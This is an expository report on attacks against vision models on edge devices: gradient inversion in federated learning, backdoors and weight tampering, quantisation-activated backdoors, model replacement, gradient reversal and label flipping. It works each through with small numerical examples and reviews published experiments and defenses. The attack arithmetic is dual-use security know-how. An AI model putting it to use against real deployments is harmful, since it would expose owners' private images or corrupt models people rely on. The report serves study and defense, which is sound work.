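# Gradient inversion, model poisoning and data poisoning against vision models on edge devices, and recovery afterwards

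## Edge vision models and where they can be attacked

A vision model is a program that takes an image and returns a prediction about it, such as what kind of object it shows or whose face it is. Almost all current vision models are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called weights. To set the weights, a training program runs labelled images through the network, measures the error as a single number (the loss), and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It works out these shifts from the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. Using the trained network to classify new images is called inference.

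Vision models used to run mostly in data centres, and devices sent their images there. Many now run on edge devices such as phones, cameras, vehicles and robots, which do the computing themselves. Tang, Hu and colleagues give obstacle detection in cars and face unlocking on phones as typical uses in *A Survey on Securing Image-Centric Edge Intelligence*. Local computing reduces delay and network traffic, works without a connection and keeps the images on the device. It also leaves the model in places that its developer does not control. Sen and Dasgupta (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Edge AI* that strangers can open, probe and reprogram a device in a public space, which is much harder to do to a server in a guarded building.

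Gradient inversion is a privacy attack in which the attacker reconstructs training images from the gradients or updates that a device shares. Model poisoning corrupts the model directly, through malicious updates during training or changes to its weights. Weight tampering is the narrower term for changing the weights of a finished model. Data poisoning corrupts the model indirectly, through added or altered training images or labels. Either kind of poisoning can lower accuracy across ordinary inputs (an availability attack) or plant a backdoor, which makes the model produce an output the attacker has chosen when a specific trigger appears in the image.

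### The life of a camera classifier

Suppose a company sells doorstep cameras that label each frame "person", "vehicle", "animal" or "empty". The table shows the model's path from the company's data centre to the doorstep.

| Stage | Possible attack | Who could mount it, and with what access |
|---|---|---|
| Central training | Data poisoning | Anyone who can get images or labels into the collection |
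| | Model poisoning | Anyone who can edit the training code or a pre-trained network the company builds on |
| Conversion and quantisation | Model poisoning | The supplier of the full-precision network or of the conversion tool |
| Release | Weight tampering | Anyone who controls the update server or can replace the download |
| Storage on the device | Weight tampering | Anyone with physical access or privileged software access |
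| Loading into memory | Weight tampering | Anyone who can write to, or induce faults in, the memory that holds the weights |
| Inference | None of the three starts here, but a trigger can set off an existing backdoor | Anyone who can put an object in front of the camera |
| Local training | Data poisoning | Anyone who can stage scenes or alter the stored images |
| Federated training | Gradient inversion | The server's operator, or anyone else who can read a camera's update |
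| | Data or model poisoning | Anyone who controls a participating camera |

During central training, the data is probably the easiest target. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) distinguish attackers who control both images and labels from those who control only the images. They consider the second case realistic because attackers often can't control the labelling. They also caution that poisoning is hard in practice, because it requires some control over training. Gradients at this stage stay on the machines that hold the images, so an attacker who can read them can most likely read the images too and has little use for gradient inversion.

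The trained network is usually too large for a cheap camera, so the company converts it to a mobile file format and quantises it. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, often eight instead of 32, which cuts the space for the weights to about a quarter. In a simple version, the converter picks a step size s and replaces each weight w with the whole number nearest to w/s. With s = 0.01, a weight of 0.5349 becomes 53, which the camera treats as 0.53, and a weight of 0.5351 becomes 54, which it treats as 0.54. Rounding has increased the difference between these two weights from 0.0002 to 0.01.

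An attacker can exploit that rounding. *SoK* (systematization of knowledge), a survey of AI on mobile devices by Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), describes a backdoor that is inactive in the full-precision network and becomes active when standard quantisation rounds the weights to eight bits. The company itself activates the backdoor when it converts the network with an ordinary tool. Vassilev and colleagues likewise warn that quantised models inherit the weaknesses of the originals and add new ones. A clean test of the full-precision network is therefore weak evidence that the file the cameras run is safe, and the company has to test that file as well.

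At release, the file ships inside an app or a firmware update. This stage is valuable to an attacker because one altered file can reach every camera. Sen and Dasgupta name compromised update servers and intercepted downloads as the two routes. Signature checks on the device can block both unless the attacker has the signing key.

Once the model file is on the device, an attacker no longer needs access to the company's systems. Huang and colleagues distinguish attackers who control the input, attackers who can reach the model file, and attackers who can observe or interfere with execution. They consider access to the file often the more practical position, because every customer receives a copy. An attacker can buy a camera and examine its model, but changing that copy doesn't harm other owners. To harm another owner, the attacker must get the altered file onto that owner's camera, for instance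 through a repackaged app, through malware with enough privileges, or by hand. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that local exposure of a model does not translate directly into an exploitable system.

Mobile frameworks load models as read-only and omit support for training, which makes tampering harder. TYPHON, an attack that Huang and colleagues describe, gets around both obstacles by rebuilding a writable version of the model, computing malicious weights without training, and overwriting selected weights. The remaining difficulty is finding which of the model's many weights matter. Other attackers leave the weights unchanged and add a branch to the network that detects a trigger. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) also counts such structural changes as model poisoning.

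At start-up the camera copies the model into working memory. If the weights sit decrypted in ordinary memory, encrypting the stored file gives little protection, and several tools can already dump models at this stage. An attacker who can also write to this memory can change the running model without altering the stored file, so checking the file would not reveal the change. A restart would reload the original weights, but an attacker who regained access could change them again.

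Next comes inference, which takes up nearly all of the camera's time. A camera that only runs inference neither computes nor shares gradients from its owner's images, so gradient inversion does not work against it. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction: an eavesdropper can intercept what devices exchange when they train together, but a model running on a single device involves no such exchange. Weight tampering works on an inference-only camera as well as on any other, because the weights are stored on the device.

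An inference-only camera is still not completely private. Vassilev and colleagues list attacks that use a finished model to test whether a given picture was in its training set, or to generate images typical of a class. These attacks concern the company's training images, though, and do not start from shared gradients. An attacker can also alter a camera's input image so that an unpoisoned model misreads it. Vassilev and colleagues call this evasion, while Tang and colleagues treat it as a form of data poisoning. Below, data poisoning refers only to training data.

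Some cameras keep learning after they are deployed. *SoK* (Wingarz, Lauscher and colleagues, 2024), an earlier survey of edge AI with the same short title, describes a mixed arrangement where a company trains the model centrally and each device then adjusts it on private data. If the camera doesn't share the results of this training, an attacker still has no gradients to invert. But data poisoning becomes easier, because a neighbour can add training images by walking past in the same odd costume every evening.

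### One round of federated learning

Federated learning joins these local efforts. The devices, called clients, keep their images and send only model updates to a server, which combines them. One round, as Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, set it out for the most common method, federated averaging, goes like this:

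1. The server sends the current weights to the participating cameras.
2. Each camera trains the model on its own labelled images (an owner may have corrected "person" to "animal" when the cat came home).
3. Each camera sends back its update: a gradient, or the total change in the weights after several training steps.
4. The server averages the updates, giving more influence to cameras with more images.
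5. The server applies the average to the model, and the next round starts.

Say three cameras hold 100, 300 and 600 images, so their shares are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. For one weight, they propose changes of +0.02, −0.01 and +0.03. The server computes 0.1 × 0.02 − 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.017 and raises the weight by that amount. It does the same for every other weight.

Step 3 makes gradient inversion possible. The attacker needs a camera's update and the weights the camera started from, and the server has both. *TIP* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the attacker starts from a dummy image, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the image until that gradient matches the real one. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) distinguishes an "honest-but-curious" attacker, who follows the protocol and only analyses what arrives, from a malicious one,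 who alters the model's structure or weights so that the updates leak more. *Dealing Doubt* (Shi, Kotevska and colleagues, 2024) also includes malicious clients among the possible attackers. Wingarz and colleagues note that when devices exchange updates directly, without a server, a camera's neighbours can also read its updates.

The same step lets clients poison the model. Wingarz and colleagues distinguish a data poisoner, who controls only the training images on some clients, from a model poisoner, who controls the client completely and can rewrite the update before sending it. The model poisoner is in a much stronger position. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) reports that under plain averaging, one such client can set the global model to anything the attacker chooses. But Vassilev and colleagues write that attacks on general accuracy usually require a large percentage of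 the clients. The two claims are compatible because the single-client result depends on a server that accepts updates of any magnitude. Parsa and colleagues describe limits on the magnitude of each update as already common.

Research on poisoning and research on inversion make nearly opposite assumptions about whom to trust. *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025) notes that most work on malicious updates assumes a trusted server and suspects only the clients, while in the standard inversion scenario the server is the attacker. A real deployment may face both problems, and a defense against one can interfere with defending against the other. Secure aggregation, a set of cryptographic protocols, reveals only the sum of the clients' updates to the server. This protects the owners' images but, as Sen and Dasgupta observe, also stops the server from inspecting single updates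 for signs of poisoning.

### Inversion and reversal

The terminology in this area is inconsistent. A malicious client can compute an honest update, flip its sign and send the result, which pushes the model away from a good solution. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) tests this with multipliers of −10, which makes the update conspicuously large, and −2, which a simple size check may miss. The attack harms accuracy but does not recover images, so *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) classifies it as model poisoning.

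The sign-flipping attack has several names. Parsa and colleagues call it the "inverse gradient" attack, and *Federated Behavioural Planes* (2024) uses "inverted-gradient". *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (2021) calls it "sign-flipping", a special case of the "reverse gradient attack". *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning* uses "bit flipping", which elsewhere means a fault in a memory chip. The rest of this report calls the attack "gradient reversal" and uses "gradient inversion" only for the reconstruction of private images.

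Two further uses of the terminology can confuse readers. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, 2024) uses gradient inversion in the technical sense, but applies it to a malicious gradient to produce poisoned training data. The "gradient reconstruction" attacks in the survey by Huang and colleagues don't recover anyone's photographs, but restore a phone model's ability to compute gradients so that an attacker can craft misleading inputs.

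### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered or targeted images for which the model produces the attacker's chosen output. A backdoored model can have both high clean accuracy and a high attack success rate.

Suppose the doorstep model gets 960 of 1,000 test images right, a clean accuracy of 96%. An attacker then poisons its training data by pasting a small patch, such as a yellow square, onto some of the images and changing their labels to "empty". Vassilev and colleagues trace this method to a 2017 attack called BadNets. The retrained model gets 958 of the same test images right, or 95.8%, and ordinary retraining could easily shift the score by that much. But when shown 200 pictures of people wearing a yellow square, the model labels 190 of them "empty",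 an attack success rate of 95%.

The first figure barely changes because none of the 1,000 test images contains the square. If a fraction p of them did, the measured accuracy would be (1 − p) × 95.8% plus p times the accuracy on triggered images, which is at most 5% here. One triggered image in a thousand would lower the measured accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points. A company that does not know the trigger could use a test set many times larger and still find no sign of the attack.

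Availability attacks are easier to notice. Vassilev and colleagues write that they reduce accuracy so much that routine monitoring usually reveals them. Targeted poisoning of a single class falls in between. If only 30 of the 1,000 images show animals and the model gets every one wrong, clean accuracy falls by no more than three percentage points. Both measures are also needed to judge a repair. *PDLRecover* (2025) cites work on "fine-pruning", which removes parts of a network and then retrains it briefly, as having lowered attack success rates without harming accuracy on clean inputs.

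### What counts as a trusted copy

An operator who discovers an attack will want to restore a good model from a trusted copy, which is a stored version the operator believes to be unaltered. These copies can have rather different origins.

A signed release is the quantised file that the company shipped, plus a cryptographic signature that lets a device check whether the file has changed since. *Securing AI Systems* recommends this kind of integrity check, along with traceable versions. A valid signature confirms the file's origin and contents, but not that the training data were clean.

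A training checkpoint is the model's state, saved at one point in training and normally kept on the company's server. It helps if the model was poisoned during training and the company can find a checkpoint from before the attack. Some recovery methods also need a record of what the clients sent. *PDLRecover* describes one in which the server estimates each client's update from historical data and uses the estimates to restore the global model. A camera generally can't run a checkpoint directly, so the company has to convert, quantise and test it again.

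A protected set of weights stays on the device, in hardware that shields it from the rest of the system. It can be available without a network connection, unlike a server's checkpoint or a release held only on the server. But it may be incomplete. Huang and colleagues describe designs that shield only selected layers or weights and run the rest in ordinary memory, so the protected part would not be enough to rebuild the whole model. Sen and Dasgupta note that many of the smallest devices lack full hardware support for this isolation.

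## The three attacks worked through on a two-pixel image

A model small enough to work through by hand shows the basic form of all three attacks. Each image has two pixels, x = (x₁, x₂), with values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The model multiplies the pixels by the weights w = (0.5, −0.5), adds a constant b (the bias, here 0), and outputs z = w·x + b. Every image has a label y of +1 or −1, and the loss is ½(z − y)².

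The error is e = z − y, and the gradient of the loss is e·x for the weights and e for the bias. Most of what follows comes from these two expressions.

### Recovering a single image

Let image A be (0.2, 0.8) with label +1. The model outputs 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, so the error (output minus label) is −1.3. A client that trains on this image sends gradients of (−0.26, −1.04) for the weights and −1.3 for the bias. An attacker who sees these numbers can divide the weight gradients by the bias gradient to get (0.2, 0.8), the exact image. The attacker can then run the model on that image to get −0.3 and subtract the error to recover the label, since −0.3 − (−1.3) = +1.

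The division also works if the client sends a change in the weights instead of a gradient, because the learning rate multiplies both parts and cancels. Training on the same image for several steps does not hide the image either, because each step adds another multiple of it.

*R-GAP* (2020) credits this attack to Phong and colleagues and notes that removing the bias term disables it. That does not necessarily protect the image. Without the bias, the attacker still has g = (−0.26, −1.04), which is the image times an unknown error e. The attacker also knows the weights w, and so can compute w·g = e(e + y) = 0.39. Since y is +1 or −1, e must be −1.3, −0.3, 0.3 or 1.3, and only −1.3 gives pixel values between 0 and 1.

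The same division works at any fully connected layer of a deep network (one where each output has its own weight for every input). For output k, the gradient is dₖ·x for the weights and dₖ for the bias, where x is the layer's input and dₖ is the rate at which the loss changes with that output. The later layers and the choice of loss affect only dₖ, which cancels in the division. In *Inverting Gradients*, Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) proved that a single input to a network of such layers can always be recovered if each layer has at least one non-zero dₖ. The condition fails when the model fits an image perfectly, because the gradient is then zero and the attacker cannot distinguish that image from any other that the model fits perfectly. Geiping and colleagues add that this rarely happens in practice.

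The bigger obstacle to attacking a camera is that the division recovers only the input to a fully connected layer, and image networks rarely begin with one. They usually begin with convolutions, which apply the same few weights at every position. *Analysing Training-Data Leakage from Gradients through Linear Systems and Gradient Matching* (2022) attributes the exact solution for fully connected layers to their lack of weight sharing. If a convolution multiplies both pixels by one shared weight, the gradient for that weight is d₁x₁ + d₂x₂, a single number that mixes the two pixels.

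An attacker can still apply the division to a later fully connected layer, but this returns the features that the earlier layers computed, not the image. Working back from the features to the image is harder. *ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that many networks use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and so destroys some information. *A Survey on Gradient Inversion* (2022) describes attacks that still work back through convolutions one layer at a time by solving linear equations.

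### Two images in a batch

*Perfect Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (2024) notes that clients seldom train on one image at a time. They usually average the gradients over a batch. Let image B be (0.6, 0.4) with label −1. The model outputs 0.1, so the error is 1.1 and the gradient is (0.66, 0.44) for the weights and 1.1 for the bias. Averaging these with the gradients from image A gives (0.2, −0.3) for the weights and −0.1 for the bias. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient now gives (−2, 3), which is not a valid image.

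The ratio is a sum of the images, each weighted by its share of the total error. Here the shares are −1.3/−0.2 = 6.5 and 1.1/−0.2 = −5.5, so the attacker gets 6.5A − 5.5B. If B had the label +1 instead, both errors would be negative and the ratio would be about (0.36, 0.64). That result is arguably worse for the attacker, because it looks like a valid image but is a blend of A and B.

No method can recover A and B in this case, because the attacker has three numbers and needs four pixel values. For example, the images (0.31, 0.91) and (0.73, 0.53), with labels +1 and −1, produce exactly the same average gradient as A and B.

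Batching defeats the simple division but does not guarantee privacy, because real layers have many outputs and each output mixes the images in different proportions. *SPEAR++* (2025) builds on a result by Dimitrov and colleagues, who write the gradient of a layer as the product of two matrices, one holding the derivatives dₖ for every image and the other holding the images. If both matrices have full rank and the batch is no larger than the layer's number of inputs or outputs, the attacker can separate the two by finding a single square matrix with one row per image. ReLU makes this matrix easier to find because it sets about half of the derivatives to zero. The attack is easiest when an output is active for only one image in the batch, because plain division then works again. Gong and colleagues describe malicious servers that choose the weights to make this happen.

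### Gradient matching

When division fails, the attacker can fall back on the dummy-image search described earlier. In its basic form, the problem is to find

x̂ = the x that minimises ‖∇L(x) − g‖²

where g is the observed gradient and ∇L(x) is the gradient that a candidate image x would produce.

For image A, suppose the attacker knows the label and starts from a uniform grey, (0.5, 0.5). The model outputs 0, so the error is −1 and the candidate's gradient is (−0.5, −0.5) for the weights and −1 for the bias. Its squared distance from the observed gradient is 0.44. The attacker reduces this distance by gradient descent on the pixels. One step with step size 0.1 moves the candidate to roughly (0.41, 0.65) and lowers the distance to 0.16. Further steps can bring it to (0.2, 0.8), where the distance is zero. If the label is unknown, the attacker can search for it along with the image.

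Geiping and colleagues replaced the squared distance with one minus the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, a measure that ignores their lengths. They argue that a gradient's length mostly reflects how far training has progressed, and that its direction holds more information about the image.

A perfect match does not prove that the reconstruction is correct. For the batch above, the search could end at A and B or at the false pair, and the distance would be zero either way. This problem is less severe in large networks because they have so many weights. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) trains a network with 2.7 million weights on 32 × 32 colour images, which have only 3,072 values each. A naive count of one equation per weight gives enough equations for almost 900 images. But the equations are nonlinear, and Geiping and colleagues stress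 that the search can be difficult even when the weights outnumber the pixels. According to Gong and colleagues, attackers who only observe are usually limited to batches of fewer than 64 images. How recognisable the results are, and how much prior knowledge of natural images helps, have to be determined by experiment.

### Averaging and gradient reversal

Model poisoning depends more on how the server combines updates than on the model. Suppose ten clients each send a change for one weight, and the server averages the changes equally. Nine clients are honest and send +1. If the tenth were honest too, the average would be +1. The table shows what happens when the tenth is dishonest.

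| Tenth client sends | Average | Effect on the weight |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1 | Honest step |
| −1 | 0.8 | Slower step in the right direction |
| −9 | 0 | No step |
| −10 | −0.1 | Small step in the wrong direction |
| −19 | −1 | Full step in the wrong direction |

A plain gradient reversal therefore reduces progress by only a fifth. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023) gives the general rule. If M of K clients send the honest average multiplied by −ε, the overall average changes sign once ε exceeds K/M − 1. With one attacker in ten clients, the threshold is 9, so the multiplier of −10 in the aircraft-engine study would just exceed it. A multiplier of −2 would change the sign only if attackers made up more than a third of the clients, and an unscaled reversal only if they made up more than half.

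These thresholds assume that the honest clients agree. If five instead send +1 and four send −1, the honest updates add up to only 1, and the tenth client can reverse the step by sending anything below −1. Disagreement like this seems to be common. *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* cites measurements in which the standard deviation across clients exceeded the mean, so a modest shift was enough to flip the sign of many coordinates.

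The averaging arithmetic is the same for a deep network, because the server adds up the numbers whatever the weights do. A small enough step against the honest direction also increases any smooth loss. The arithmetic does not predict how much accuracy the model loses over many rounds.

### Replacing the model

A single attacker can also set the weighted average to any value it likes, as long as its own weight isn't zero, as *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved. With ten equal clients, the attacker multiplies the desired average by ten and subtracts the sum of what the others sent. To get an average of −3 in the example above, it sends −30 − 9 = −39.

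This requires knowing the other updates, which a hacked camera normally would not. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found a way around that. They write the server's rule as

new G = G + (η/n) × (sum of the clients' changes)

where G is the global model, n the total number of clients and η the server's learning rate. To turn G into a model X of its choice, the attacker sends the change (n/η)(X − G) and ignores everyone else. Near the end of training this is a good approximation, because the honest changes largely cancel out.

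Suppose the attacker wants the two-pixel model to have weights w = (2, −0.5), so that a bright first pixel pushes the output strongly towards +1. Image B, whose label is −1, would then get an output of 1.0 instead of 0.1. The required change is (1.5, 0), so with ten clients and η = 1, the attacker sends (15, 0). If the honest changes to the first weight add up to −0.4, that weight becomes 1.96 instead of 2, and the attack has essentially succeeded. Early in training, when the other nine clients are each still sending +1 for that weight, it would overshoot the target and become 2.9.

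The attacker does not need to know n or η. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest raising the factor each round and checking how well the backdoor works. A factor that is too small still moves the model part of the way. Here, a factor of 5 would move it about halfway. When the server weights clients by their number of images, the factor under plain averaging is one divided by the attacker's share of the images. The camera with 600 of the 1,000 images in the earlier example would need a factor of only 1.67.

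All this assumes that the server doesn't limit the size of the changes clients send. A change of 15 stands out if honest clients send changes of 0.1. Experiments are also needed to find out whether an attacker can stay within such limits and still succeed.

### A false label

In data poisoning, the attacker controls only the training data. The simplest such attack is label flipping. If image A is labelled −1 instead of +1, the output is still −0.3 but the error becomes 0.7. The gradient is then (0.14, 0.56) for the weights and 0.7 for the bias, compared with (−0.26, −1.04) and −1.3 for the correct label. It points in the opposite direction and is a little over half as long, so a client that computes it correctly still moves the model's output away from the correct label.

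Flipping the label from +1 to −1 raises the error by 2, which reverses the direction of the update only if the model's current output z lies between −1 and 1. At z = −1.5, the error would be −2.5 with the original label and −0.5 with the flipped one, so both labels would push the model in the same direction.

Label flipping also weakens as the model moves towards the false label, because the error shrinks and so does the gradient. If the training set contains nine copies of A with the correct label and one with the wrong label, the loss is lowest at z = 0.8, the average of the ten labels, so the prediction stays positive. A client that writes its own updates can keep making them as large as it likes.

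For a deep network with one output and the same loss, the gradient is (z − y) times the gradient of z, so flipping the label still gives a gradient in exactly the same or the opposite direction. Most classifiers, however, have one output per class. Flipping a label then changes the error on only two outputs, and the new gradient is usually not the reverse of the old one.

### How far poisoned data can reach

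The attacker can change the pixels as well as the label, but every gradient must still come from a permitted example. Pixels in the two-pixel model can't be negative, so the two weight gradients from a single image never have opposite signs. Neither can exceed 1.5 in size at the current weights. Combining several images allows opposite signs, as with A and B, but the average gradient can't be larger than the largest gradient from a single image. With a learning rate of 0.1, one training step on permitted images raises the first weight by at most 0.1, whereas the attacker sent a change of 15 in the model-replacement attack.

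Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi make the same point about real networks. An attacker can adjust only 3,072 values in a 32 × 32 colour image, far fewer than the number of weights in a typical network, so there may be no image that produces a given malicious gradient. In their experiments, data poisoning was less effective overall than sending malicious gradients, but it sometimes ruined a network completely.

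Theorists appear to disagree about how much the restriction matters. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves that if an attacker can steer the global model to some target with malicious gradients that converge over time, a poisoned dataset can bring the model as close to that target as the attacker wants. The result applies to personalised federated learning, where each client keeps its own model alongside the shared one. The proof assumes a convex loss (one without misleading local minima) and a system in which any user with enough consistent data ends up with the model that the data imply. The attacker can therefore pick a harmful local model and invent enough data to produce it.

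In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) proved that when a server averages only the most mutually consistent updates, arbitrary updates can hurt accuracy on unseen data more than any data poisoning. The gap at least doubles, up to a constant factor, when a third of the clients are malicious, and it widens as their share approaches half. The proof uses a constructed worst case and does not cover smaller shares, although a simulation with 15 clients showed a gap for those as well.

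The two results are compatible because Farhadkhani and colleagues study where an attacker can steer the model, while Boudou and colleagues study how badly it then performs on new data. Boudou and colleagues agree that data poisoning and model poisoning have similar worst cases on the training data. They attribute the difference on new data to two limits on data poisoning. The attacker's gradients must come from the loss function, and the attacker must choose the dataset before training starts. A client that sends arbitrary updates can instead watch the other clients and react during training.

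Neither theorem establishes what happens in a deep network, whose loss is not convex, but the distinction is still useful in practice. Boudou and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that could let a camera prove it computed its update from a dataset it had committed to, without revealing the images. Such a proof would rule out the change of 15, but it would not catch a camera that trains correctly on image A with the label −1.

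## Experiments on reconstructing images from gradients

Researchers have run experiments to find out how much of a photograph an attacker can recover from a real network, which the two-pixel model can't show. Zhu, Liu and Han ran the first in 2019, in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, using the dummy-image search. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) note in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* that the public code for that work attacked small, shallow networks. In 2020, Geiping and colleagues recovered larger images from ResNets, a widely used family of convolutional networks.

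Researchers usually sort the attacks into three families. Optimisation-based attacks search over pixel values. Generative attacks search over the inputs of an image generator, so every candidate looks like a plausible picture. Analytic attacks solve equations, as in the division on the two-pixel model.

### The standard objective and its priors

Most optimisation-based attacks still use some version of the objective from Geiping and colleagues:

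x̂ = the x that minimises 1 − cos(∇L(x), g) + λ·TV(x)

The first part is the cosine distance from the previous section, which is about 0.055 for the grey starting image in the two-pixel example. TV stands for total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with values 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 scores 0.2, while a row with 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 scores 1.2. Photographs are mostly smooth, unlike random noise, so this term steers the search towards candidates that resemble photographs in general, but it contains no information about the client's own photograph.

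Batch normalisation can give the attacker more information about the images. A batch-normalisation layer subtracts a mean from each channel of features and divides by a standard deviation. It computes both from the current batch in training mode, but uses running averages stored during earlier training in inference mode. Clients often return these averages with their updates, and an attacker can then penalise candidate images whose feature statistics differ from them.

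Valadi and colleagues improved on this by extracting the client's batch mean from the running average, which is mostly old information. With the usual settings, the new average is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the batch mean. The server already has the old average because it sent it to the client, so it can compute the batch mean as 10 × new − 9 × old. If the average moves from 0.50 to 0.53, the batch mean was 0.80. The calculation is exact when the client takes a single training step.

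### Scoring a reconstruction

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures pixel error on a logarithmic scale. For pixel values between 0 and 1, a PSNR of 20 decibels (dB) means a root-mean-square error of 0.1, and 10 dB means 0.32. If the true pixel values were spread evenly over that range, a plain grey image would score 10.8 dB, so a reconstruction at 10 or 11 dB may contain nothing of the original.

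SSIM (structural similarity) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches. For patches x and y with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σₓᵧ, it is

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂))

where c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1, and images with unrelated structure score close to 0. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) feeds both images through a pre-trained network and measures the distance between their internal features, so lower is better.

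None of these scores directly measures whether someone could recognise the person in the picture. Matching the overall colour raises a reconstruction's SSIM, so Valadi and colleagues also inspected their images by eye.

### Tests on current vision models

In a study revised in 2026, Valadi and colleagues assume an honest-but-curious server that sees each client's individual update. Most of their other choices favour the attacker. Except in one test with batches of 16, each client trains on one image for one step, and the attacker knows the label. For the ImageNet tests, they chose the most vulnerable of five candidate images and attacked each model 30 times.

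A failed attack is ambiguous, because the gradient may not reveal the image or the search may simply have got lost. To tell these apart, Valadi and colleagues built a probe that moves in a straight line from random noise x₀ to the true image x*:

x(α) = (1 − α)x₀ + αx*

At points along the line to the true image, the probe compares the next step with ten random steps of the same length. The non-specificity rate ν is the share of comparisons in which at least one random step lowers the objective more. A ν near 0 means the objective favours the true image, while a ν near 1 means a search starting from noise has nothing to guide it towards that image. The probe needs the true image, so it is a tool for developers, and it takes much less computation than a full attack.

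The first experiment compared two versions of ResNet18 with the same depth and width. The pre-activation version applies normalisation and ReLU before each convolution, and the post-activation version applies them afterwards. With the models in training mode and batches of 16 small images, the attack recovered recognisable content from the pre-activation version and nothing meaningful from the other. The SSIM scores, 0.054 and 0.041 respectively, barely reflected this difference. The post-activation version did leak when the client ran it in inference mode.

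Valadi and colleagues attribute this to the normalisation. In training mode, the layer's mean and standard deviation depend on the image the attacker is trying to reconstruct, which complicates the relationship between image and gradient. In inference mode they are fixed, so the layer only scales and shifts its input.

Valadi and colleagues tested gradient inversion on object detectors, which locate several objects in a frame and draw a box around each. They believe theirs is the first such test, and it is probably the one in this section most relevant to cameras. They attacked three detectors with one image per batch.

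| Detector | ν in training mode | ν in inference mode | Result of the full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8-nano | 0.97 | 0.00 | Nothing in training mode, faint structure in inference mode |
| RetinaNet | 0.88 | 0.68 | Nothing in either mode |
| DETR | 0.91 | 0.91 | Nothing in either mode |

The YOLOv8-nano leak is hard to exploit because a client would have to depart from standard practice: developers normally train this detector with batch normalisation in training mode. The attack also worked only in double-precision arithmetic, because the objective varied by only about 10⁻¹⁰ along the entire path. The RetinaNet result is in some ways stronger, because developers usually fine-tune that detector with frozen normalisation and it resisted the attack even then. However, the evidence is thin, because each setting was tested on one target image and the YOLOv8-nano had random weights.

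Results were similar for five modern classifiers at the usual ImageNet resolution of 224 × 224 pixels. Swin-T, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a set of patches), leaked coarse shapes and colours, with an SSIM of 0.387. SwinV2-T and ConvNeXt-T leaked only traces of colour, while MaxViT-T and ViT-B/16 leaked almost nothing. When the batch contained two images instead of one, the Swin-T reconstruction also became noise.

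These results don't apply to every network. When Valadi and colleagues adapted Swin-T and SwinV2-T to 32 × 32 images by reducing the early downsampling, both became fully vulnerable. They warn that common medical-imaging set-ups, which use small convolutional networks and low-resolution images, resemble the configurations they found vulnerable. A cheap camera may well use a similar set-up. Their conclusions also don't cover attackers who have an image generator or another learned prior.

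### Two surveys and three stronger attacks

Two review papers from USENIX Security 2025 differ in emphasis. Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, rank gradient inversion among the most critical threats to federated learning. Du, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, conclude from their own experiments that the attacks are constrained, fragile and easy to defend against. They proved that reconstruction gets harder as clients take more local training steps, and found that the attacks worked only early in training.

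*Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), presented at the same conference, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Its attack, FedLeak, matches only the largest half of the gradient entries by magnitude and damps steps that would overshoot. It uses no image generator or batch-normalisation statistics. Against a small pre-trained ResNet10, it reached 20.1 dB on ImageNet with batches of 16 and 19.0 dB with batches of 64.

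More local steps weakened FedLeak considerably. On microscope images of lung and colon tissue, PSNR fell from 18.4 dB after one step to 13.6 dB after twelve steps, roughly one pass through a client's 200 images. Three volunteers judged that about 20% of the reconstructions in this experiment showed the same content as the originals, compared with 0.35% for an older attack that used a generator. A 20% rate is a serious leak if the images are medical records or pictures of someone's front door.

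In *Cracking Federated Privacy*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) split the search for the image into two stages. The first aligns the direction of the gradient, and the second corrects the size of its individual entries. With one image per batch and a ResNet-18 with random weights, they reached 47.7 dB on 32 × 32 images, a pixel error of about 0.4%, compared with 25.5 dB for the best earlier attack in their comparison. On 224 × 224 faces they reached 20.6 dB. Their advantage largely disappeared at batches of 16 or more. They also recovered images from trained models, contrary to the finding that gradients leak images only early in training.

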